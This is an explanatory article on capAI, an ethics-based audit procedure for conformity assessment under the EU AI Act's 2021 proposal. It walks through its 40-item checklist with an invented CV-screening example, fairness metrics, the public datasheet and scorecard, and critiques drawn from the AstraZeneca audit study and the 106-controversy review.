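# capAI: an ethics-based audit procedure for conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

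## What is capAI, and what gap in the EU AI Act was it meant to fill?

capAI is a procedure for checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The name is short for "conformity assessment procedure for AI". A conformity assessment is the process by which the maker of a regulated product shows, before selling it, that the product meets the legal requirements. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022) set out the procedure in *capAI*, a 91-page report written mainly for organisations that develop AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. An organisation that follows it fills in a confidential checklist, an entry for a public EU database and, if it wishes, a scorecard for customers.

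Luciano Floridi, Matthias Holweg, Mariarosaria Taddeo, Javier Amaya Silva, Jakob Mökander and Yuni Wen developed capAI at Oxford University's Saïd Business School, the Oxford Internet Institute and the University of Bologna's Centre for Digital Ethics. Floridi is a philosopher of information and Holweg a professor of operations management, and capAI draws on both fields. It checks each stage of an AI system's development against ethical principles, much as a manufacturer inspects a production line. The authors released version 1.0 on 23 March 2022. That day, Floridi, Taddeo and Mökander presented it as a "world-first approach" in *Academics launch new report to help protect society from unethical AI* (2022). SSRN, an online repository for working papers, lists a revision dated 22 July 2022.

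In a footnote, *capAI* discloses the interests of two of its authors. Taddeo chaired the board of Noovle S.p.A., an Italian cloud-computing company. Floridi had been a member of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018. The group wrote the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, and the Commission derived the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from those guidelines. Floridi therefore contributed both to the principles behind the law and to the procedure for checking compliance with it.

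### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission published its proposal for an AI Act on 21 April 2021. The EU adopted the Act, with changes, in 2024, so capAI is based on a draft.

The Commission sorted uses of AI by risk. It proposed to ban a few outright, including social scoring by public authorities and systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques in ways likely to harm them. It also proposed to ban police use of real-time facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. Companies could sell high-risk systems, the next category, if they met a set of requirements. Chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes would carry a duty to inform people that they were dealing with AI. All other systems would face no new obligations. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official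 summary of the proposal, puts the vast majority of AI systems in this last group, including spam filters and AI-enabled video games.

High-risk systems came in two kinds. Some were safety components of products that already needed third-party checks, such as medical devices, toys and machinery. The rest were "stand-alone" systems in eight areas, which the Commission listed in Annex III of the proposal:

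- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- access to essential services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

The Commission's rules classified AI systems by their intended purpose. The same text classifier could be low-risk when it sorted spam and high-risk when it sorted job applications. capAI is unreliable on this point. It describes low-risk systems as those that neither use personal data nor make predictions affecting people, a test that appears nowhere in the Commission's rules. A spam filter, for example, processes personal mail but still fell outside the high-risk group. capAI also states that most AI systems are probably high-risk, a few pages after reporting the Commission's opposite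 view.

Most of the duties fell on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the proposal, a company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have had to manage the system's risks throughout its life and train and test it on data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The software would have had to log its operation automatically, come with clear instructions, allow effective human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company would also have needed a quality management system (written policies and procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI) and technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge whether the software complied.

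With all this in place, the company would carry out the conformity assessment. If the software passed, the company would sign a declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for compliance, and keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. It would then add the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements and may move freely within the EU market, and register the software in a public database.

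Under the proposal, the company still had duties after the sale. It had to carry out post-market monitoring, which meant systematically collecting and analyzing data on how the system performed in use. It also had to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, and correct or withdraw software that no longer complied. A substantial modification required a new assessment. Fines for prohibited practices and for breaches of the data requirements could reach €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. For most other breaches, the maximum was €20 million or 4%.

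### Who would carry out the assessment

Article 43 of the proposal set different conformity assessment routes for different systems. For AI inside a regulated product, the new requirements became part of the checks the product already had to pass. Most stand-alone systems went through internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system without outside involvement. Some biometric systems needed assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to carry out such assessments.

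The choice for biometric systems depended on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to one, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission could issue its own "common specifications", with the same effect, where standards were missing or inadequate.

| High-risk system | Route under the 2021 proposal |
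|---|---|
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The product's existing sectoral assessment |
| Stand-alone system in any of the seven non-biometric areas | Internal control |
| Biometric system, with harmonised standards or common specifications applied | Internal control or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, with standards only partly applied, or with no standards or specifications available | Notified body |

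For credit-scoring systems that banks placed on the market or put into service themselves, the conformity assessment was part of existing banking supervision.

So the company with the recruitment software would have judged its own product. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the proposal, gives three reasons: regulation was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative, and expertise in auditing AI was "only now being accumulated". The Commission counted on strong enforcement after release to make up for the lack of an outside check beforehand. It also reserved the power to move other stand-alone systems to the notified-body route later, depending on how well internal control worked and how much capacity the notified bodies had.

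### What the proposal left open

The Commission's proposal set out who must assess an AI system and when, but gave providers little guidance on how. Floridi and his co-authors call the conformity assessment the key means of enforcing the Act and observe that the proposal "neither prescribes nor details the form" it should take. For instance, the proposal required data to be free of errors but did not specify what to measure, what error rate would be tolerable or what record would satisfy an inspector.

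The vagueness was partly deliberate. In the memorandum, the Commission explains that the precise technical solutions might come from standards, other specifications or the provider's own engineering judgement, and argues that this flexibility helps keep up with technical progress. Standards bodies were therefore due to address much of what capAI covered. Following a harmonised standard would bring a presumption of conformity, which no academic protocol could offer. A provider that completed capAI would have organised its evidence, but would still have to show that the evidence met the law.

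Mökander and Floridi, who also co-wrote capAI, had already described the problem in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (November 2021), written with Maria Axente and Federico Casolari. They read the proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, though it described this in other words. They defined auditing broadly, as a structured process for checking an entity's past or present behaviour against relevant principles, regulations or norms. On that definition, internal control is an internal audit, a notified body's work is an external audit, and post-market monitoring is a continuous audit.

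This translation let them apply what researchers already knew about audits. Internal auditors can see how a system came about and can influence its design while there is still time, but they may collude with the colleagues they are checking. External auditors have less reason to flatter the company, and less access to its internal processes. Either kind needs a baseline definite enough to check against, and here Mökander and colleagues found the proposal wanting. Completely error-free data, they argued, may be unattainable in practice, and rules that nobody can put into operation tend to end in box-ticking. They gave other examples:

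- Providers had to keep logs for an "appropriate" period, with no indication of how long that was or who would decide.
- Notified bodies had to carry out periodic audits of quality management systems, at no stated interval.
- The duty to report a serious incident began once the provider had established a causal link between system and incident, which is often hard to do when harm arises indirectly and over time.
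- Providers had no guidance on choosing between definitions of fairness that cannot all hold at once, such as demographic parity and equality of opportunity.

Their other main concern was that providers would assess most high-risk systems themselves, without the public learning how. As a warning, they cited Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated exhaust gases during emissions tests. They suggested that the EU require providers to disclose the assessment process, including the trade-offs behind a design, or have independent third parties conduct ad hoc audits of providers' quality management systems.

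The paper ended with two main requests, for verifiable criteria and for stronger safeguards around internal checks. capAI, which followed four months later, mainly addresses the first. Academics can write a checklist and specify the evidence each item needs, but they cannot make a company publish its assessment or admit an outside auditor. In capAI, the checklist stays confidential and the public scorecard is voluntary.

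capAI also took over a mistake from the 2021 paper. Mökander and colleagues wrote that a provider of any stand-alone system could use internal control only if the system fully complied with the requirements, and needed a notified body if compliance was partial or harmonised standards did not yet exist. They noticed that this was circular, since a provider cannot know whether its system complies before assessing it. The circle disappears in the text of Article 43, where the test is whether the provider has applied the standards, and where it concerns biometric systems alone. An early chapter of capAI ties the notified body to biometric systems, as Article 43 does, but a later one reprints the 2021 flowchart. The difference is a large one in practice. No harmonised standards under the Act existed in 2022, so a recruitment company relying on the flowchart would have gone looking for a notified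 body. Under Article 43 it had to use internal control, the very route for which the authors designed capAI.

### Two intended uses

capAI is meant chiefly for providers who assess their own stand-alone high-risk systems. Its introduction states that it "satisfies all requirements for conformity assessments based on internal control" and is ready to go. The chapter on the procedure, however, warns that the Act's requirements are extensive and that capAI helps with only some of them. capAI also states that a notified body could work through the same material in an external assessment.

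capAI was also intended for providers of lower-risk systems. The Commission encouraged these providers to adopt voluntary codes of conduct, in which they might accept the high-risk requirements or make further commitments, for example on environmental sustainability or access for people with disabilities. The Commission gave no guidance on whether or how anyone would check that a company kept to its code. Mökander and colleagues called this "a missed opportunity" and warned of "ethics bluewashing", their term for unsubstantiated claims that make an AI system look more ethical than it is. With capAI, a company could document what it had done to honour its commitments, using the same procedure as a high-risk provider but without signing a declaration of conformity. However, while a provider of recruitment software must meet requirements set by law, a company with a voluntary code may write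 its own principles, so the significance of a good result depends on how demanding those principles are.

The capAI paper also recommends the procedure for AI inside regulated products, as a supplement to the sectoral checks. Holweg said at the launch he hoped capAI would become "a standard process for all AI systems".

Floridi and colleagues promise an "independent, comparable, quantifiable, and accountable assessment" for all these uses. In *capAI*, "independent" means that the audit is separate from day-to-day management, and the auditor may be a government body, an outside contractor, an industry association or a specially designated unit within the company itself. The Commission set a stricter standard for notified bodies, which had to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system.

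## How does a capAI assessment work, from design to retirement?

The main part of a capAI assessment is the internal review protocol, a checklist of 40 items that follows an AI system from its design to its shutdown. Each item consists of a condition to meet, the evidence to supply and the person who answers. *capAI* divides the answers among four roles:

- the top manager responsible for AI, who has to justify the system inside and outside the organisation (7 items)
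- the project manager, who leads its development or purchase (15 items)
- the data scientist, who leads the technical work (6 items)
- the product owner, who is responsible for how the system performs (12 items)

Each of these people ensures that a condition is met and also confirms it. An independent auditor is then supposed to verify their answers, but the form has no space for the auditor's findings.

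International standards for ordinary software describe four stages: concept, development, operation and retirement. Floridi and colleagues added a fifth, evaluation, because a machine-learning model infers its answers statistically and can pick up biases that only thorough testing will expose. Staff complete the 40 items in order, and 31 of them fall in the first three stages because early decisions affect performance most.

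Take an invented example: a company develops software that reads CVs and shortlists applicants for jobs.

### Design (items 1–9)

| Item | What the organisation must have done | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defined values to guide AI development | Description of the values | Top manager |
| 2 | Communicated them externally | How it did so | Top manager |
| 3 | Communicated them to internal project stakeholders | How it did so | Top manager |
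| 4 | Defined a governance framework for AI projects | How it will ensure and demonstrate adherence to the values | Top manager |
| 5 | Assigned responsibility for that adherence | Name of the person | Top manager |
| 6 | Defined and documented the system's objectives | Short description | Project manager |
| 7 | Assessed the system against the values | Ethical assessment | Project manager |
| 8 | Defined performance criteria | Requirement specification | Project manager |
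| 9 | Assessed the overall environmental impact | Impact assessment | Project manager |

Items 1 to 5 concern the organisation as a whole, so the company can reuse most of its answers for its next system. Under item 7, the company assesses the system against the values it wrote down under item 1. If the CV company chose fairness and transparency, its project manager must assess the tool against both, without a template or pass mark.

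Item 8 sets the criteria that items 20, 26 and 31 later check the system against. *capAI* advises settling these criteria before anyone writes software, because managers and data scientists under pressure to finish may otherwise redefine success to fit the results. The criteria should cover robustness (how good the predictions are) and fairness (how results differ between groups), and the AI should perform better than the process it replaces.

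Simple accuracy can mislead. If only 5 in 100 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is right 95% of the time. For such lopsided cases, capAI recommends combining precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, with recall, the share of suitable applicants whom the tool shortlists:

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

A false negative here is a suitable applicant whom the tool rejects. The CV company could satisfy item 8 by requiring either an overall recall of at least 0.70 or a difference of no more than 0.05 between recall for men and recall for women.

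The explanatory chapters also recommend a cost-benefit analysis and a review of operational, security and legal risks before development begins, but the design checklist has no item for either.

### Development (items 10–20)

| Item | What the organisation must have done | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Documented the data | List of data used | Project manager |
| 11 | Checked the data for representativeness, relevance, accuracy, traceability and completeness | Data impact assessment | Project manager |
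| 12 | Addressed the risks found | Handling of missing or unbalanced data, scaling, normalisation | Project manager |
| 13 | Assessed compliance with data protection law | Compliance assessment, with a list of protected attributes | Project manager |
| 14 | Documented the source of the model | Source | Project manager |
| 15 | Assessed the choice of model for fairness, explainability and robustness | List of risks | Project manager |
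| 16 | Addressed those risks | List of countermeasures | Project manager |
| 17 | Defined a validation strategy | Brief description | Project manager |
| 18 | Documented performance in the training environment | Training-set results against the objectives | Data scientist |
| 19 | Documented the hyperparameters (settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate) | Reasons for the settings | Data scientist |
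| 20 | Shown that the model meets the performance criteria | Documentation of performance | Project manager |

The CV company trains its model on past applications, each labelled suitable or unsuitable. If "suitable" means that recruiters hired the person, the model will learn the recruiters' preferences, including any preference for men. *capAI* illustrates the danger with COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. COMPAS used arrests of defendants and their relatives as a stand-in for the risk of committing a crime, although police watch minority groups more closely and so arrest their members more often.

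An AI system can still discriminate by sex after the applicant's sex is deleted from the data, because other details, such as a career break, may reveal it. Data scientists should therefore test how strongly each feature correlates with protected attributes such as sex or race, and document the result. capAI sets no threshold, so they must decide whether a correlation is large enough to need correcting.

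For item 11, capAI suggests two existing templates, one of them the French data protection authority's privacy impact assessment. In a later chapter, capAI warns that frameworks rooted in data protection tend to cover only specific concerns such as privacy. The CV company could complete the French template without learning whether its training data contained too few women. For protected attributes, capAI includes a table of American and Australian law. For Europe, it cites an article on housing discrimination and lists four EU directives by number, so a European provider has to work out its own list of protected attributes for item 13.

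The company then splits its labelled CVs into three sets, commonly 50%, 25% and 25%. It trains the model on the first set and uses the second, the validation set, to compare and adjust versions. It keeps the third for the final test, so that the score measures how well the model handles CVs that were not used to develop it.

### Evaluation (items 21–31)

| Item | What the organisation must have done | Evidence | Who answers |
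|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Defined a testing strategy | Short description | Project manager |
| 22 | Documented performance in the testing environment | Test-set results in statistical terms | Data scientist |
| 23 | Tested the model on extreme values and protected attributes | Short description of performance | Data scientist |
| 24 | Identified patterns of failure | Failure analysis, such as error curves or a study of wrong predictions | Data scientist |
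| 25 | Addressed the key failure modes | How it resolved or accounted for them | Data scientist |
| 26 | Shown that the model meets the performance criteria | Documentation of performance | Project manager |
| 27 | Documented the deployment strategy | Short description | Product owner |
| 28 | Documented the serving strategy (how predictions reach users) | Short description | Product owner |
| 29 | Identified the risks of both strategies | Short description | Product owner |
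| 30 | Addressed those risks | How it resolved or accounted for them | Product owner |
| 31 | Shown that the model meets the performance criteria in production | Performance in production | Product owner |

Suppose the company's test set contains 200 suitable applicants, 100 men and 100 women, and the tool shortlists 80 of the men and 60 of the women. Overall recall is 140 ÷ 200, or 0.70. For men it is 0.80 and for women 0.60.

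The tool passes item 26 if the company had set an overall recall of 0.70 under item 8, but fails if it had set a maximum gap of 0.05 between the sexes. Item 23 should reveal the gap of 0.20 in either case, but it requires only a description. Item 25 requires the company to address key failure modes, but the company decides whether the gap is one of them.

In its explanatory chapter on evaluation, *capAI* advises developers to calculate several fairness measures and to specify an interval within which a result counts as fair. It lists 18 measures and definitions to choose from but gives no values for the interval.

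The choice can decide the result. Suppose the test set also included 200 unsuitable applicants, again 100 of each sex, and the tool wrongly shortlisted 10 of the men and 30 of the women.

| Measure | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of suitable applicants shortlisted (equal opportunity difference) | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted (false positive rate) | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
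| Share of all applicants shortlisted (statistical parity difference) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Average of the first two gaps (average odds difference) | – | – | 0 |

The tool shortlists men and women at the same rate, so its statistical parity difference is zero, but it rejects 40 suitable women and only 20 suitable men. The average odds difference is also zero, because the gaps in true and false positive rates cancel out. Reporting only one of these metrics would make the tool seem fair. capAI advises developers to discuss with stakeholders what a fair outcome would be before choosing a metric, but its checklist doesn't require evidence of that discussion.

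A company whose model fails testing should first look for more relevant data, then retrain and test again. It can also change the algorithm or its settings. Once the model passes, the product owner takes over and usually runs a pilot. In a "canary deployment", the company releases the system to a small group of users and watches for problems before releasing it to everyone.

Item 31 requires results from production, which a pilot can supply. But the conformity assessment must come before the system reaches the market or goes into service, and capAI does not explain how to obtain production results by then. A pilot that screened real job applicants might already count as putting the system into service.

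### Operation (items 32–38)

| Item | What the organisation must have done | Evidence | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Identified the risks of changing data quality and data drift | Short description | Product owner |
| 33 | Identified the risks of model decay | Short description | Product owner |
| 34 | Defined a strategy for monitoring and addressing both | Outline, such as error classes and critical thresholds | Product owner |
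| 35 | Set periodic reviews against the ethical values | Schedule and format | Top manager |
| 36 | Defined a strategy for continuous updates | Frequency of updates, documentation of model changes | Product owner |
| 37 | Established a complaints process for users | Short description, such as a point of contact | Product owner |
| 38 | Defined a process for resolving problems | Outline | Product owner |

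Data drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, and model decay is a decline in the system's performance. *capAI* gives the example of models trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, which performed poorly once people's behaviour had changed. Decay may take days in card-fraud detection and years in image search. The CV tool's performance might decline gradually as new job titles and qualifications appear.

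Under item 34, the CV company again chooses its own thresholds. It might investigate whenever recall falls below 0.65 or the gap between men and women exceeds 0.05. It also needs a way to measure recall in use, which is harder than in testing because nobody normally learns whether a rejected applicant was suitable. Recruiters could read a random sample of rejected CVs each month.

The complaints process in item 37 is for "users of the AI system". In the 2021 proposal, the user was the person or organisation operating a system, in this case the employer. A company could therefore meet item 37 with a helpdesk for employers and offer nothing to rejected applicants, who have the most reason to complain. For item 38, capAI suggests recording each problem, the solution and the reason for it, whether the fix is permanent or temporary, and how well it worked.

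Nearly all the operation items concern plans, so a provider could answer them before launch. Only item 36, on documenting model changes, clearly calls for a record of what happened after launch. The explanatory chapters recommend logging problems and the action taken, but the checklist has no item for the number of complaints received or the findings of the periodic reviews.

### Retirement (items 39–40)

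Under item 39, the product owner must document the risks of taking the system out of service. For item 40, the top manager outlines a strategy for managing these risks, including what will happen to data records, access to the model and connections to other systems.

When the CV company withdraws its tool, employers will need notice and another way to screen applicants. The company will still hold CVs, past predictions and source code, and must decide what to delete, keep or transfer. *capAI* notes that some applications may have to keep records for years as evidence of high-stakes predictions. A rejected applicant who alleged discrimination would need such records, but data protection law limits how long the company may keep personal data.

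### The summary datasheet

The summary datasheet contains the information that the 2021 proposal required for the EU's public database. *capAI* lists twelve entries:

- contact details for the provider, for anyone submitting the information on its behalf and for its authorised representative (three entries)
- the system's trade name, intended purpose and status, and the member states where it is or has been available (four entries)
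- the details of any notified body's certificate, and a scanned copy (two entries)
- the EU declaration of conformity
- electronic instructions for use, except for certain law enforcement, migration and border control systems
- an optional web address for more information

Because the CV company assesses its own tool, it would leave the certificate entries blank. Most of the other entries are administrative, and the company could complete them without consulting the checklist. capAI's executive summary describes the datasheet as a summary of the system's "purpose, functionality and performance", but none of its twelve entries is for performance. The recall of 0.60 for women would appear in the database only if the company had included it in the instructions for use or on the linked page.

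### The external scorecard

After completing the checklist, the provider prepares the external scorecard, a voluntary summary for customers. *capAI* includes a sample scorecard for CommendIXAI, a fictional system that recommends products to shoppers.

| Panel | What the provider states | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The system's objective and functionality | Analyses past purchases and browsing to tailor offers |
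| Values | The values behind its development | Fairness, transparency and inclusion |
| Data | Type and origin of the data, how the provider secured consent, any use of protected attributes | Proprietary and private data, none from outside; consent in compliance with data protection law; uses gender and age |
| Governance | Person responsible, contact for complaints, dates of deployment and of the last and next review | The chief technology officer, with an email address; deployed May 2019, updated June 2021, next update June 2022 |

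A shopper would learn whom to contact and that the system uses gender and age. The sample lists fairness as a value but doesn't show whether men and women, or older and younger customers, receive equally good offers. The CV company could fill in all four panels truthfully without disclosing its test results.

*CompAI*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University (van Schaik, 2023), criticises the panels for making no reference to robustness, fairness or privacy. The criticism is too strong on privacy, since the provider must explain how it obtained consent, but the panels do omit test results on robustness and fairness. A section on "bias and explanation" promised in an early chapter of capAI is missing from the later specification. capAI also likens the scorecard to a model card, a short public document about a machine-learning model. Van Schaik notes that model cards describe how a model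 performs.

### The missing risk score

*capAI* promises a "quantifiable" assessment. According to the chapter on its outputs, the scorecard condenses information about the system into "an overall risk score". The chapter on the scorecard only suggests that providers add a quantitative risk score to the four panels. Neither chapter includes a formula, scale or weights. The chapter on evaluation defines individual fairness measures but no way to combine them, and the CommendIXAI sample shows no score.

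The SSRN page for *capAI* has no description of what changed in the July 2022 revision. A copy stamped by SSRN and posted in September 2023 is still labeled version 1.0, with the original date, and it also lacks a formula. Van Schaik, who built software to guide companies through capAI, repeated the claim about an overall risk score, but his software's scorecard does not include one.

He also observed that the checklist only measures whether certain documentation is present. This is true of most items, though items 20, 26 and 31 require the model to meet its criteria. To allow finer comparisons, he added five maturity levels to each item, from no documentation to continuous improvement. The average of these levels measures how well a company manages its paperwork and processes, so a dangerous system with excellent records could score highly.

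Under item 22, a provider reports performance in statistical terms, such as recall, that anyone with the same data can check. Comparing two assessments is harder because each provider picks its own measures and thresholds. Suppose a rival of the CV company tests its tool on the same 200 suitable applicants and shortlists 82 men and 76 women. Its recall is 0.79, with a gap of 0.06 between men and women. If the rival has set a maximum gap of 0.05, its tool fails item 26. The first company's tool has a lower recall of 0.70 and a wider gap of 0.20, but it passes on overall recall.

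## Why base the audit on ethics, and what are the objections?

Floridi and colleagues wanted an audit to do more than check an AI system against the AI Act's requirements one by one, because they regard obeying the law as the minimum. In *capAI*, they follow the Commission's expert group in calling an AI system trustworthy if it is lawful, technically robust and ethical. They arrange these qualities in a "sand cone", an image from Kasra Ferdows and Arnoud De Meyer, who argued in 1990 that a manufacturer's capabilities build on one another.

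Legal compliance forms the base of the cone. Technical robustness comes next, which capAI describes as performing to expectations "under all conceivable scenarios". Adherence to ethical norms is at the top, and a company can assess it only once the two lower layers are in place. According to capAI, this top layer is the hardest to judge because it depends on how well the company has handled trade-offs between values.

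capAI gives two reasons for going beyond the law. Legislation may lag behind a fast-moving technology, and a decision may deserve scrutiny even when it is legal. Suppose the CV-screening tool marked down applicants who had never done an internship. That might be legal and still shut out people who could not afford to work unpaid. capAI also adopts a premise from operations management, that a company that develops and runs AI through a standard, auditable process will avoid the most common failures. Carmakers and hospitals already manage quality this way.

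The cone separates and orders the three qualities too neatly. capAI describes them as closely intertwined, since a technical weakness can produce bias and bias can amount to unlawful discrimination. No test covers every conceivable scenario, so if the cone is read literally, no system would reach the top layer. capAI's 40 items also don't follow the cone's order. They begin with the company's values, reach data protection law at item 13 and confirm the model's performance at item 20.

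Another objection is that Floridi and colleagues describe their focus as "post legal compliance" yet offer capAI as a way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. They assume that ethical norms set the highest standard and therefore include what the law requires. For the CV company, that would be true only if the values it listed under item 1 covered everything in the Act, including requirements such as automatic logging.

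### How ethics-based auditing works

An ethics-based audit uses stated ethical principles as its baseline. capAI avoids the phrase "ethical auditing", which could mean honest auditing.

In a code of conduct, a company says what it intends to do. An audit compares what the company did with a baseline it set in advance. For example, the CV company's code might say "We treat all applicants fairly." To audit that promise, someone would need a definite criterion, such as the maximum gap in recall that the company could set under item 8, and a test result to compare with it.

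A functionality audit examines the reasoning behind a system's decisions, a code audit examines its source code, and an impact audit examines the effects of its outputs. Floridi and colleagues write that capAI combines elements of all three, although none of its 40 items requires a review of source code.

Mökander and Floridi set out the method a year before capAI, in *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (2021). They argued that auditors should help identify and communicate the values a system embodies, and make sure that people have asked the right questions, rather than codify ethics. They thought such audits could improve decisions, prevent harm and help people contest decisions made about them. Their short commentary included no trial of the method. capAI also describes the benefits as potential rather than guaranteed.

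### The 106 controversies

capAI's main evidence for the premise about common failures is a review of 106 cases in which AI systems caused public controversy. The review comes from *The Reputational Risks of AI* (2022), by Holweg, Wen and Rupert Younger. Half the cases concerned privacy, 30% concerned bias (31% in the accompanying chart), and 14% concerned explainability, where people could not learn how a system had reached its decision. The remaining 5% were unclear. The earliest case dates from 2011 and the median case from 2017.

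An article from Saïd Business School (2022) gives examples. DeepMind, a Google company, developed an app using the records of 1.6 million patients of a London hospital trust, and neither organisation had explicitly told the patients. Apple's credit card, launched in 2019, reportedly gave one man a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although her credit score was higher.

Neither capAI nor the article explains where the researchers looked for cases or how they decided which to include, though a later paper by two of the capAI researchers gives some indication. *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures* (Wen and Holweg, 2023) defines an AI ethical failure as a deployed application that violates social norms and draws public criticism as a result, which excludes failures that nobody notices.

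Such a sample can show which problems turn into scandals but not how common failures are, because that would require knowing how many AI systems were in use and how many failed without publicity. The proportions of different kinds of failure in the sample may also mislead. A woman rejected by the CV tool sees only her own rejection and cannot tell that the tool misses more suitable women than suitable men, so this kind of bias could be widespread without producing a single case. capAI nevertheless concludes that ethical failure is "considerably more prevalent than commonly assumed". It also notes that most of the cases occurred in the previous five years, but growth in the use of AI, or in press interest, could produce the same pattern.

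Some of the cases were hard to classify as failures. For example, many dating apps recommend partners of the user's own race because users tend to prefer them. capAI describes this bias as evident but is less certain that it is a fault.

Researchers could test whether capAI prevents failures by comparing similar companies with and without the procedure, or at least by checking which of the 106 failures the 40 items would have caught. capAI reports neither test. The second would involve much guesswork. For example, Item 13 would have required an assessment of DeepMind's compliance with data protection law, but a project manager who believed that the hospital's permission was enough could have completed the item in good faith.

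capAI's conclusion includes a commercial argument as well: in most cases, damage to reputation, legal costs and penalties will outweigh the effort of completing the checklist. Wen and Holweg's own figures give the part about reputation little support. They tracked share returns and news sentiment for Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft from four weeks before to four weeks after the first critical report on each company's facial recognition program. They found short-term variations and could not isolate any significant long-term effect. An eight-week window could hardly have revealed one, and four of the world's richest companies are a poor guide to a small software firm. Still, the reputational cost that capAI asks managers to fear remains unmeasured.

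In the same paper, Wen and Holweg list recent attempts to put AI principles into practice, including an "ethics-based auditing protocol" by Floridi and colleagues that is very probably capAI. They add that most such attempts rest on "experimental, hypothetical ideas".

### The audit at AstraZeneca

There is better evidence on what happens when a company goes through an ethics-based audit, though the company studied did not use capAI. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit. They sat in on meetings, read working documents and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each.

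AstraZeneca published five principles for data and AI in November 2020, covering privacy and security, transparency, fairness, accountability and human oversight. In the last quarter of 2021, it hired a professional services firm, which the study does not name, to assess how far its staff had adopted them. The auditors examined the company's overall governance of AI and then studied selected projects in depth. They interviewed decision-makers and reviewed documents, but did not inspect source code or datasets or test any model.

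The difficulties that Mökander and Floridi observed would be familiar to anyone who has tried to introduce a policy in a large company:

- Staff disagreed about what counted as AI. One manager said his team did no AI projects, only large-scale analytics with long-established statistical techniques.
- The company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to choose which projects they would see.
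- Research staff thought of risk in terms of patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts.
- For systems bought from suppliers, neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully examine the training data. A participant who had asked a partner for the data had not received it.
- AstraZeneca spent more than six months writing its principles and another year introducing them, and parts of the company were still unaware of the compliance document when the audit took place.

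The AstraZeneca audit lasted 14 weeks and took about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. About four full-time employees had also coordinated the company's AI governance during 2020 and 2021. At €50 an hour, the 2,000 hours would cost €100,000. Mökander and Floridi cite a European Commission estimate that certifying one AI system under the Act would cost €16,800 to €23,000 on average. The two costs are not directly comparable because the audit covered a whole company and several projects. But the audit also left out the technical tests that capAI requires of every system.

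The upcoming audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave business areas a reason to set up ways of showing that they followed them. Mökander and Floridi chose to study the difficulties of auditing rather than measure its effects on AI systems, so it is unknown whether AstraZeneca's AI became any fairer or safer. They accept that an audit of processes cannot verify what impact a self-learning system will have over time. They also disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, and they describe the precautions they took, including telling everyone involved that the research would be critical. They expect other large companies to face similar problems. A ten-person start-up would not have to deal with rival business areas, but it might struggle to find 2,000 hours for an audit.

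### Independence

Floridi and colleagues want auditors to work outside the regular chain of command, but the four people who answer capAI's 40 items, from the top manager to the data scientist, belong to that chain. Floridi and colleagues respond with a division of labour used in financial auditing, in which management makes claims about the system and an independent auditor verifies them.

capAI provides for only half of this arrangement, because its form has no space for the auditor's findings. The CV company could complete every document before any auditor had looked at its tool. This is a flaw in capAI itself and would be easy to mend. The larger weakness, about which Mökander and colleagues had warned in 2021, comes from letting providers assess their own systems, and any procedure for internal control would share it.

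Paying an outside auditor solves part of the problem. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) distinguish between internal auditors, contractors, and third parties, who have no contract with the company. They warn that a contractor may cater to the client's interests and lend credibility to "audit washing". AstraZeneca's auditor had no stake in any one project, but AstraZeneca was its client, so it would count as a contractor under this scheme. In capAI's terms, the same firm is independent because it stands outside the company's day-to-day management.

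capAI acknowledges among its known limitations that a company may withhold information or temporarily change a system's behaviour during an audit, and that auditors can miss fraud by managers altogether. It also proposes that when an AI system fails, both its owner and a lenient auditor should lose their licences. capAI creates no such licences, so this remedy would depend on governments.

### Documents without substance

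Van Schaik's remark that capAI's checklist mostly measures whether documentation is present reflects an older worry about checklists in general. In the AstraZeneca study, Mökander and Floridi cite research on both sides. Checklists can turn improvised practices into a regular process and strengthen the position of employees who want to raise a concern, but they can also reduce an audit to box-ticking.

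AstraZeneca's auditors avoided yes-or-no questions and instead asked managers and developers how and why they had built a system, and what evidence could show that it was fair. One auditor said that the rich information came from listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions. Mökander and Floridi, who also co-wrote capAI, submitted their study of the audit to a journal on 17 March 2022, six days before capAI's release, so they had already seen the advantages of conversation over forms.

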